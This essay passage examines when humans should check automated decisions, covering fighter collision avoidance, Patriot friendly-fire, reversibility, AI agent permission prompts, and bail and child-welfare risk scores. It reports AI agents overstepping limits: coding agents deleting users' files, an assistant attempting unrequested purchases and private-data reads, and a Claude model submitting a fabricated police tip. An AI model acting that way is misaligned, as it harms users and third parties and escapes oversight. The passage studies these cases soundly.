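An F-16 pilot can black out in a hard turn, and an unconscious pilot has a time ratio of zero. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up hard, without any action by the pilot. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes how the system rescued a student pilot who had lost consciousness in training.

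The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop it, counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The head of the company's Israeli arm gave the same figures in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

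Engineers first tried to solve the problem with warnings. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the F-16 received six different warning systems but its accident rate did not change. An unconscious pilot couldn't respond to a warning, and conscious pilots found the early ones so annoying that they ignored them or switched them off. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* therefore ranks avoiding nuisance activations above recovering the aircraft. Auto GCAS acts only at the last instant, so a pilot who can avoid the ground has almost all the available time to do so. The pilot can also override the system.

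Lockheed Martin does not publish a rate of unwanted activations alongside its count of rescues. The military aviation site Fighter Sweep quotes a test squadron pilot who recalled three unwanted activations in 1,000 hours of flying, plus one during a strafing run over rising ground. This is an anecdote, and test pilots may fly in ways that trigger the system more often. If the rate were three per 1,000 hours and each of the 600 F-16s that Lockheed Martin mentions flew 200 hours a year, there would be 360 unwanted pull-ups a year, compared with about one rescue.

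The system could still be well worth having, because a pilot can cancel an unwanted pull-up, while a missed rescue usually means a death. If those figures were right, the system would save more aircraft than it destroyed as long as fewer than one in 360 unwanted pull-ups caused a crash.

### Patriot in Iraq

Fast automation can also be wrong. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an assessment for the US Army, Hawley (2007) reports that American units fired on nine enemy ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%.

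The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot computer classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the aircraft's identification equipment had probably lost power, so it did not answer the battery's electronic challenge. The battery had also not loaded one of the identification codes that coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

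The crew had about one minute to decide. That would have been long enough to help, because the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited for its flight path to change. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack but not this war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, while Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles. When missiles are this rare compared with aircraft, a large share of the alarms can be false, as in breast screening. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

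Giving operators more control would help only if they could use it. Hawley reports that earlier tests had shown the system could misclassify aircraft, but nobody had fully fixed the problem or covered it in the crews' training. Crews practised routines instead of difficult judgements. Even under a different procedure, an operator with the same training and one minute to decide might still have approved the launch.

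The Patriot crew had more time than the Tupolev's pilots, and much more than an F-16 pilot about to hit the ground. But the main reason to trust Auto GCAS and TCAS more than Patriot is that an unnecessary climb or pull-up usually does little harm, whereas an unnecessary missile launch can kill an aircrew. A low time ratio means that a person can't correct the machine in time. To decide whether the machine should act alone, we also need to know how often it is wrong in the conditions it will meet, and how much harm its errors do.

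### Who set the deadline?

Time pressure is often a design choice. The car in the earlier example gave its driver 7 seconds' warning, but it could have been designed to give more. If it had been travelling at 72 km/h, the same alarm 210 metres from the lorry would have left the driver about 9 seconds to start braking instead of 5. When a manufacturer cites the driver's lack of time as a reason to remove the driver, its own design may have caused the problem.

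Designers can also reduce the time a person needs. In the experiments Zhang and colleagues combined, holding a device slowed drivers by 1.33 seconds on average, so letting drivers watch a fixed screen but not hold a phone could recover much of that time. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to alarms with sound or vibration than to purely visual ones, although this result comes from only a few studies.

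This objection is strong for driving and for most office decisions. Many organisations could easily give a reviewer a day instead of a minute. The objection is weaker for a pilot who has blacked out near the ground, or for a battery under attack, because the terrain or the enemy largely determines the deadline. Officers who watch for nuclear missiles have only minutes for similar reasons.

### Deciding beforehand

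When nobody can think fast enough during an event, people can do much of the thinking in advance. A trading firm can set its software to stop buying after losing $1 million in a day. Managers may spend weeks choosing that limit, so their time ratio is high even if the software loses the money in seconds. A rule that crews must always follow TCAS works the same way.

However, the Patriot crews were also carrying out decisions made in advance. Engineers had based the computer's criteria on the many types of anti-radar missile in the world, but the Ministry of Defence's inquiry concluded that they should have used the known threat from Iraq. The rules for firing in self-defence were also too weak to protect friendly aircraft. US Central Command found that the crew had followed those rules and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed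 in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

One person's mistake in an advance decision can affect every case the decision governs. The people who make the decision have time to test it, but they must foresee the conditions in which it will apply, and someone needs the authority to change it when those conditions change. The Defense Science Board proposed safe return corridors, routes that friendly aircraft could use to fly home. Agreeing on these corridors in advance makes the later decision about whether to fire easier, because a crew that sees an aircraft in a corridor has a reason to hold fire without having to identify it from scratch.

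### Buying time with a safe state

Another remedy is a safe state, a condition the system can stay in without serious harm while people think. A lift can stop with its doors closed, and a bank can hold a suspicious transfer. If a driver doesn't respond to an alarm, a car may be able to slow down and pull onto the hard shoulder. The driver who had 5 seconds to brake then has several minutes to work out what went wrong.

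Whether a state is safe depends on where the system is. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway has replaced one hazard with another. Some safe states are also temporary. A drone can hover while it waits for instructions, but only until its battery runs low, so we can recalculate the time ratio using the remaining battery life as the time available. Pausing can also cause problems. A bank that holds every unusual transfer will delay some people's rent. That harm may be small compared with the benefit of delaying an act that nobody can undo.

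There is no safe state when every option, including doing nothing, could soon cause serious harm. An airliner can't stop in the air while its crew argues about whether to climb. A nuclear reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so the operators at Three Mile Island still had to cool it. If a Patriot crew holds fire, it protects the pilot if the target is a friendly aircraft but exposes the battery if the target is a missile.

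In these cases, requiring a person's approval at the last moment provides a real check only if even the slowest competent people could diagnose the problem in time. If they can't, the organisation has to rely on the machine within limits that people set and tested beforehand. If tests can't show that the machine is reliable enough, the organisation needs to either change the situation, for example by keeping aircraft further apart, or not use the system there.

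## Does it matter whether the action can be undone?

An action is reversible if someone notices its effect and can undo it in time, without unacceptable expense or effort. When a bank's software pays the wrong person, the bank can usually recover the money if the customer complains that afternoon. The same payment is irreversible if the customer doesn't look at the statement for a year and the recipient has by then spent the money and moved abroad.

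Reversibility is different from severity. If a faulty program locks all 5,000 of a company's staff out of their accounts, work stops, but an administrator may be able to restore access in ten minutes. If the program deletes the only copy of a photograph of someone's lunch, the loss is permanent but hardly matters. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, therefore sort a machine's actions by both reversibility and impact. In their scheme, software blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person.

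### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that people who compare only average payoffs will choose irreversible actions too often. The averages leave out the benefit of being able to choose differently after learning more, which economists call option value.

Suppose a government can flood a valley for a reservoir now or wait a year. The reservoir would be worth 5 in the first year and 40 after that. There is a 30% chance that botanists will discover a plant that makes the unflooded valley worth 100. Otherwise the unflooded valley is worth nothing. The botanists will know within the year.

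| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Flood now | 5 + 40 = 45 |
| Never flood | 0.3 × 100 = 30 |
| Wait a year, then choose | 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 = 58 |

A government that compared only the first two choices would flood the valley. Waiting loses the first year's 5 but is still better than flooding now by 13, because the government can keep the valley if the plant is there. If it could drain the reservoir and restore the valley for free, flooding now would be worth 63 and the government would have no reason to wait.

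The government would also have no reason to wait if nobody was looking for the plant. It would know no more after a year than before, and its best option then would be to flood the valley for 40. Similarly, pausing a machine for a person's approval is useful only if the person learns something during the pause. A reviewer who clicks "approve" without reading delays the action without making the decision better informed.

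### What an undo button is worth

Suppose a machine makes an error in 5% of cases, a person catches 60% of the errors, and each check costs 2 in labour and delay. If an error costs 100, the check saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3 per case, which is more than it costs. If someone can undo the error for 10, the check saves only 0.3, which is less than it costs. These figures ignore cases where the person overrides a correct decision.

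They also assume that someone always notices the error in time. If people notice only a share n of errors in time, and the rest cost the full 100, then the average cost of an error is

10n + 100(1 − n)

The check is worthwhile when this average is above about 67, which happens when n is below about 37%. An organisation that can easily reverse its mistakes but rarely notices them should therefore check beforehand.

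Reversible mistakes can also become irreversible when a machine repeats them. A shop can refund one overcharged customer in minutes. If its software overcharges 200,000 customers for six months, some will have paid overdraft fees or missed their rent by the time the refunds arrive.

### When waiting can't be undone

Inaction can be irreversible too, although the argument from option value assumes that waiting keeps the choices open. If a car's emergency brake waited for the driver's approval, the car might hit a pedestrian before the driver responded. A patient with a fast-moving infection may die while a request for antibiotics sits in a queue. Fear of losing the chance to respond also puts pressure on officers who watch for a nuclear attack.

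In the net-benefit formula, L, the loss from a missed error, depends partly on whether the machine's action can be undone, and W, the loss from a wrong override, depends partly on whether a refusal can be undone. Suppose the reviewer in the example also wrongly blocks 5% of the machine's correct actions, which is 4.75% of all cases. If the machine can try again the next day, W might be 1, for an average loss of about 0.05 per case, and the check would still be worthwhile when L is 100. But if W is also 100, the average loss is 4.75, which is more than the 3 that the check saves.

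Requiring human approval is easiest to justify when the action can't be undone but a refusal can. For example, a company can't reverse the permanent deletion of its archive, but if someone refuses the deletion today, the company can still delete the archive tomorrow. When neither the action nor the refusal can be undone and the system has no safe state to wait in, the case for requiring approval depends on whether the person or the machine is more likely to be right.

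A good check can be more valuable when an action can't be undone, but permanence alone doesn't give the reviewer the knowledge or attention to check it well. AI agents are a good test of this because their users review many actions in a day.

### How permanent is the damage?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as editing files, running commands or filling in web forms. Many agents show a permission prompt before some actions so that the user can allow or refuse them. Users can often turn these prompts off with a setting known as "YOLO mode", after "you only live once".

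In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the cases where it was clear how much the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. Among those where it was clear whether the user noticed the damage, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later, and 8% never did. People seldom post about trivial damage or damage they haven't seen, so the reports probably overstate how often damage is permanent and understate how often it goes unnoticed.

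A prompt may also leave the user unable to tell what they can undo. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". That symbol also stands for the user's home folder, which the command deleted instead. A user who saw the command beforehand could easily have thought it would delete a single file. Zhong and colleagues count uninformative prompts as a cause in 31 of the reports, and users letting the agent act without asking as a cause in 80.

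### Approval fatigue

Professionals say they consider reversibility. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 69.2% said they were less likely to let an agent delete files than to grant other requests. One interviewee kept backups so that mistakes could be undone.

Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access. An agent with read-only access can't change a file, but it can leak what it reads, and nobody can undo a leak. The owner can replace a leaked password, but not a leaked medical history. Most respondents recognised this danger, and 61.7% said they would never let an agent see sensitive data.

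A third of them (33.6%) also said they had become less careful about prompts over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. This is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request because there are so many. It adds to people's tendency to miss rare errors. One interviewee with three hours left before a deadline described not reading anything.

Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, approve 93% of its prompts. Users may have been careless, or 93% of the requests may have been fine, so software shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as proof that the user would want the next action approved too. Salerno and colleagues recommend that each prompt show whether and how the user can reverse the action, with stronger warnings for permanent actions.

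### An experiment on permission prompts

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied what people allow by asking 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant. The assistant attempted 18 actions over a simulated day of email and travel. The user's tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

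One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. They allowed 96 of 238 attempts at overreach, or 40.3%. The table shows how often they allowed each action. Yan did not sort the actions by reversibility, so the last column is based on whether such actions can usually be undone.

| Overreach | Allowed | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | No, but it does little harm |
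| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | Often, by cancelling |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | No |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | No |
| Read private messages | 35% | No |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | Perhaps, with a refund |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | Only until someone sees it |

People allowed the permanent deletion exactly as often as the insurance, so there is no sign here that permanence by itself made them more careful. Allowing both equally may have been sensible, since an old timesheet could easily be worth less than $12, and a simulation with 34 people can't give a definite answer. Overall, people allowed 40% of the overreach, but only 32% without the phone call.

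These people did improve on the agent acting alone, which would have carried out all seven actions. They blocked about 60% of the overreach and wrongly refused about 6% of the actions the user needed. But 39% of the assistant's actions were overreach, presumably far more than a usable product would attempt. If an overreach and a wrong refusal were equally harmful, approvals by the same reviewers would do more harm than good once overreach fell below about 9% of actions. If each overreach were ten times as harmful as a wrong refusal, the threshold would be about 1%. Overreach might be that much more harmful partly because its effects can be permanent. Real users may also do worse than these participants, who had only 18 prompts to answer.

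### Why rules written beforehand did worse

The previous section suggested that people can escape time pressure by deciding in advance. Yan tested a version of this with another 35 people, who wrote rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

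After statistical adjustment, the people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions one by one (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, but the gap was similar among those recruited at the start.

The main reason is that 114 of the 140 rules were "ask", which postponed the decision. When prompted, people approved 133 of 199 attempts at overreach. Only 15 more went ahead because of an "allow" rule. Yan can't say why this group approved so much. Some of the most cautious people had chosen "never" and so didn't see those prompts, which would raise the approval rate among the rest. But this can't be the whole explanation, because more overreach went ahead in total.

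Pilots must follow their collision-avoidance system, so what to do is decided before the emergency, whereas a rule to ask a person leaves the decision until later. In Yan's experiment, a "never" rule for private information would have blocked two kinds of overreach and nothing the user needed, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. The others didn't know what would come up that day, so it was reasonable for them to stay flexible, but they then used that flexibility badly.

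Firm rules can block actions the user wants when they cover too broad a category. A rule against all spending would have stopped the lounge pass, but also the airport ride the user had requested. A rule limited to permanent deletion, or to messages to strangers, might be easier to commit to.

### Making more actions reversible

Designers can make more actions reversible instead of asking people to judge permanent ones. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files. It records a snapshot after each command so that the agent can go back if something goes wrong. At the end, the user sees a list of the changes and decides whether to keep them, since the agent can't make them permanent itself.

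In tests of YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the damage looked like part of the task, but the user could still reject it at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%) and interrupted the user less.

This makes the person's decision easier, because "Your home folder will be gone" is much easier to judge than a line of code, and the person has to judge only once. YoloFS still asks before an agent reads sensitive files, because no snapshot can reverse a leak. But users could start accepting the final list of changes out of habit, without reading it, which would only postpone the damage.

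For other reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown. The action goes ahead unless the user cancels it, and the user may be able to undo it afterwards. The countdown removes most of the delay, but it protects only people who are watching the screen.

Neither method works well once an action's effects leave the user's own systems. A company can hold a draft letter indefinitely, but after sending it, the company depends on the recipient to ignore it.

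### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the website contained no description of the killer.

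Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A model fills in a form in much the same way whether the form orders a newsletter or names a witness, so a list of forbidden operations can easily miss actions that can't be undone.

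Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police on 7 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to them. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

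A phone call on 19 July would probably have been enough to withdraw the tip, but for more than two months nobody knew there was anything to withdraw. The police website held the tip but didn't indicate that a machine had written it. Anthropic's logs recorded where it came from, but nobody at the company had noticed.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The tip's impact was minimal largely because a spam filter blocked it. If the filter had let it through, detectives could have spent weeks looking for a person who didn't exist, and they couldn't have got that time back.

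A human check would probably have worked here, because anyone who read the message would have known that a language model hadn't witnessed a murder. But someone approving every click in the test might well have stopped reading before this page came up. A prompt that appeared only for forms sent to outside organisations would have been rarer and easier to take seriously.

The software would also have had to hold the form until someone approved it. Fortune mentions a separate case in which an Anthropic model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

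Organisations that rely on undoing mistakes need to know how long they take to notice them. Many programs keep deleted files for 30 days before erasing them. If the model had deleted a file instead of sending a tip, and Anthropic had taken the same 72 days to notice, the file would have been erased six weeks before Anthropic noticed.

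## Do decisions about values need a person?

In the net-benefit formula, L is the harm from a missed error and W is the harm from a wrong override. For many decisions, people disagree about how much each kind of harm matters, so nobody can look up L and W, although we have treated them so far as if someone could.

A court weighs a defendant's freedom against public safety, and a child-protection agency weighs a child's safety against a family's privacy. People often say that a machine shouldn't make such decisions, but they may be making any of three claims:

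- People choose better than machines when values conflict.
- People have the authority to choose, and machines don't.
- People can refuse an order that a machine would carry out.

Only the claim that people choose better is an ordinary prediction about outcomes, which we can test by comparing decisions. If people have the authority to choose, they have it even when they choose badly, just as voters have the right to elect a poor candidate. The power to refuse may matter enormously in one decision after making no difference in 10,000 ordinary ones.

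### The threshold in a bail decision

Whether to detain a defendant before trial can look like a purely factual question about how dangerous the person is. Let r be the probability that the defendant will offend if released, C_r the cost of releasing someone who offends, and C_d the cost of detaining a harmless person. Release has an expected cost of r·C_r, and detention has an expected cost of (1 − r)·C_d. A judge who wants to minimise the expected cost should therefore detain when

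r > C_d / (C_d + C_r)

| How bad is releasing someone who offends, compared with detaining a harmless person? | Detain if the risk is above | Decision at a risk of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter as bad | 80% | Release |
| Equally bad | 50% | Release |
| Four times as bad | 20% | Detain |

Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 defendants a 30% risk of offending if released. About 30 will offend if the judge releases them all, while detaining them all will jail about 70 people who would not have offended. Two judges who trust the model completely can still disagree about which outcome is worse, and no data on the model's accuracy can settle their disagreement.

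A judge can still use evidence to learn what each kind of harm involves. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes a Kentucky man, Keith White, who couldn't pay bail of $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. People can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, studied a Kentucky programme that automatically released people arrested for minor offences. It cut the total hours they spent in jail by 43% and raised the rate of missed court dates by 3.3 percentage points, with no significant effect on new arrests. Someone still has to decide whether the extra freedom was worth the missed court dates.

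Designers make another value choice when they decide what a model should predict. Kentucky's risk score predicted "misconduct", which could mean a new arrest or a missed court date, though most people would consider a robbery much worse than a missed hearing. The score in use from 2011 added two points for a defendant without a verified, settled local address, and only one for a previous conviction for violent crime. A manager at the Bail Project, a charity, told The Intercept (2020) that its homeless clients in Kentucky return to court when the charity helps them. A prediction that someone will miss court doesn't show whether the right response is jail or help getting there.

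### Does the person belong in each case?

We can set out the argument for a person as follows:

1. The right decision depends on how to weigh competing goods.
2. Accurate predictions can't supply the weights.
3. People must therefore supply them.
4. So a person should decide each case.

The first three steps are plausible, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. People can supply the weights beforehand, when they choose what the machine predicts and where to set the threshold.

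In June 2011, Kentucky law began recommending release without money bail for every defendant who scored below 14 on a risk scale from 0 to 24, which was about 90% of cases. Judges already had access to each defendant's risk level, but had released only 32% of defendants without money bail. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched what the judges were already doing. The scores didn't determine which cut-off to use, so the legislators' choice of 14 reflected how much jail they considered acceptable, and software that applied that cut-off would have been applying their values.

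A defender of case-by-case judgement can reply that the harm done by each kind of mistake varies from one defendant to the next. Suppose releasing someone who offends is normally four times as bad as detaining a harmless person, so the threshold for detention is a 20% risk of offending. Now suppose a defendant with a 25% risk is the only carer for a disabled parent, which doubles the harm of detaining them. The threshold rises to 33%, so the judge should release them. Legislators could add an exception for carers, but they couldn't list every circumstance that might matter. This seems to me the best reason to want a person in each case, though it depends on the person noticing such circumstances and giving them sensible weight.

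The law sometimes leaves people to weigh values in context. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) considers hiring software whose maker has built in a statistical measure of fairness. Because the employer's overseer has to protect applicants' fundamental rights, the overseer isn't bound by that measure and must apply EU discrimination law, which has relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition. This makes it hard to tell which of the software's outputs are wrong, or whether the software has unduly influenced the overseer.

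A person may also weigh mistakes in a way that few people would defend. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can see it when a judge detains someone who would have been harmless. Suppose the public considers the two mistakes equally bad, but the judge expects four times as much blame for a bad release. The judge will then detain people once their risk of committing a crime reaches 20%, instead of 50%.

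Albright's results suggest that blame affects judges. After the 2011 law, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants, from a base of 31%. Judges seem to have consulted the risk levels in about 80% of cases even before the law, so new information can't explain most of the change. Albright argues that judges released more people because they could now share the blame for a bad release with the legislature. If so, they had been strict partly to protect themselves.

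### Kentucky's unequal leniency

Even if judges apply the wrong weights on average, their discretion might still serve other values, such as equal treatment. In an earlier version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) tested this on about 142,000 Kentucky cases from 2011 to 2013. The law recommended leniency for low- and moderate-risk defendants but made no recommendation for high-risk ones, so Albright could compare how the two groups' treatment changed and attribute the difference to the law.

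Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores were about equally likely to avoid money bail. The law raised that likelihood by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. After the law, Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the gap would have been 3.3 points, due to Black defendants' higher average risk scores.

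Megan Stevenson, who also studied the reform, told The Intercept that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones. Albright found that most of the racial gap came from differences between judges. Judges with a larger share of Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Each 10-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with a response about 4 points smaller. Once Albright allowed each judge to respond differently to the law, the gap shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant.

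So the gap could have arisen even if every judge had treated Black and white defendants alike. If one judge accepts the legislature's weights and another keeps the old ones, two people with the same score will get different treatment depending on where the police arrested them. Letting each official settle the values has this drawback whatever the official's motives.

Judges' discretion also made the law less effective at its main purpose, reducing the burden of the state's jail population. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal policy group, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations, but it rose by only 4, from 63% to 67%. Some of the judges' departures may have been wise, but the evidence described earlier on bail judges elsewhere gives little reason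 to assume that most were.

### Child-welfare workers and racial gaps

In child protection, discretion seems to have served equality better. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared the decisions of the Allegheny County hotline workers described earlier with a rule that would investigate every child whom the risk-scoring software rated as high-risk.

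| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone (estimated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the software | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Workers before the software | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

These figures come from a second analysis, which the researchers ran after the county sent them corrected data. Their original analysis found gaps of 20 points for the software alone and 9 points for workers using it, so the correction did not change the main result.

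The bottom row of the table shows that the workers' decisions had almost the same racial gap before the software arrived as after it. The workers may therefore have kept the software from widening the gap, by deciding much as they had before, without reducing it.

A smaller gap is also not necessarily better, because if one group of children faces more danger, investigating both groups at the same rate will leave more of that group unprotected. Accuracy doesn't settle the matter, because the correction reversed the comparison. The software alone was more accurate than the workers in the original analysis (51.0% against 46.5%) but less accurate in the corrected one (48.4% against 50.4%). Both analyses measure accuracy at the software's task of predicting which children will enter foster care. The workers disagreed that this was the right thing to predict, so Stapleton and colleagues compare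 the test to scoring players at a game they aren't playing.

Where the cut-offs fall may explain part of the contrast with Kentucky. Kentucky's recommendation covered 90% of cases, so judges who followed it would have treated most defendants alike, whatever their race. The software-only rule in Allegheny County would have investigated 58% of children. With a cut-off near the middle, differences in scores can produce much larger differences in treatment. Whether discretion widens or narrows a gap therefore depends partly on the rule we compare it with.

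Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, provide stronger evidence, because they also measured what happened to the children. In a trial covering 4,681 children, they randomly chose which families' risk scores teams of social workers could see. The score summarised the family's past contact with the agency, while the workers also knew about the current allegation. The teams investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they could see the score.

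With the score available, children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. That result was just short of statistical significance, but a broader index of harm did fall significantly. The benefit was concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where workers expressed uncertainty in their notes. The workers didn't simply investigate more high-scoring families. In their notes, they paid more attention to who had custody and what had recently changed, which suggests that the score freed them to think about facts it didn't include.

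The racial gap seems to have narrowed too. Without the score, the rate at which teams investigated Black children was about 20 percentage points higher than the rate for other children. Much of this gap was among Black children with low risk scores, and it largely disappeared when teams could see the score.

To estimate what the software would have done alone, Grimon and Mills ranked the children by score and assumed that it would investigate the top 30%. Under that rule, the software would have investigated Hispanic and low-income children significantly more often than workers without the score did. Workers with the score had smaller gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income than the software alone. They also did slightly better on child harm than a best-case estimate for the software, but the difference wasn't significant.

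This is some of the best evidence that people can serve several values at once, but parts of it are weak. The trial included only 170 Black children, several differences between groups are imprecise, and nobody observed the software deciding alone. The teams also had advantages that many overseers lack. They had about five members, including a supervisor, and knew what the score left out, whereas a Kentucky judge decided alone after a few minutes on the phone.

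### Overseeing a discriminatory AI

Lawmakers often expect a human overseer to stop a biased machine from discriminating. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this expectation with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany.

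The researchers first recruited 528 people as job and loan applicants. They measured job applicants' performance by how many sums they could do in five minutes, and loan applicants' by how much of a small loan they repaid. The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if they chose someone who performed well. Some had no AI, while others saw grades from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans less strongly. The researchers told them which kind of AI they had, and warned that following the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

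The professionals followed the two AIs equally often. Without an AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured either sex but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they favoured men. The warning and the power to override the AI did not stop its bias from affecting who got the job or the loan.

But they didn't follow either AI closely. Even when one applicant's grade was well above the other's, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. They therefore probably discriminated less than the generic AI would have done alone, but also made the fair AI's results less fair by adding their own preferences.

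Choosing the fair AI did more for gender equality than asking people to oversee the generic one. But removing gender and nationality lowered the lending model's accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%, with a similar fall for the hiring model, and someone had to judge whether the gain in equality justified that loss. A bank's managers can debate this tradeoff once, with lawyers and statisticians, while a loan officer comparing two applicants can't see that it exists.

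The experiment was artificial, with small payments and only six facts about each applicant. Professionals who can interview an applicant may contribute more. But follow-up interviews with 13 participants suggest that the results could be worse in a real workplace. The interviewees saw their job as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

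### Authority, dignity and blame

Even if software applied a community's values more consistently than any official, someone could still object that the decision wasn't the software's to make. Evidence about outcomes doesn't resolve this objection, because the objection is about who has the authority to decide.

It also doesn't show that a person has to decide each case. A council that sets a speed limit exercises its authority over every driver, even if a camera issues the fines. In Kentucky, the legislature chose a cut-off, and judges could depart from it by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". Voters elect both the legislators and the judges, so we can't settle whose weights should prevail by appealing to human authority. If the legislature has settled a question, an official who quietly substitutes their own answer may undermine democratic authority.

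Two of the reasons Crootof and colleagues list for involving a person, dignity and having someone to hold liable, also don't depend on better decisions. A man who loses custody of his daughter may feel he is owed a conversation with someone who can understand what the loss means, even if he knows it is unlikely to change the result.

But putting a person in charge doesn't guarantee such a conversation. In Kentucky, a court employee interviewed the defendant in jail and then described the case to a judge over the phone, so the judge never had to hear from the defendant. If dignity is the reason for a rule, the rule should require a hearing and an explanation from someone who can change the decision, rather than just a signature on a form.

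Liability also requires control. If a clerk has ten seconds to approve each of a machine's decisions, blaming the clerk is unfair and gives the people who designed the process less reason to fix it. Mixing people and machines can also let everyone avoid blame. The Kentucky recommendation seems to have made judges more lenient by shielding them from blame, which served the legislature's purpose but could also protect a careless official. One remedy is to hold legislators or managers responsible for the target and the threshold, and the official responsible for departures from them. For each departure, the official would then have to record a reason more specific than "flight risk".

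### The power to refuse

A ruler who wants to arrest every opposition politician needs police to make the arrests, guards to hold the prisoners and clerks to prepare the papers. If enough of them refuse, the plan fails. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

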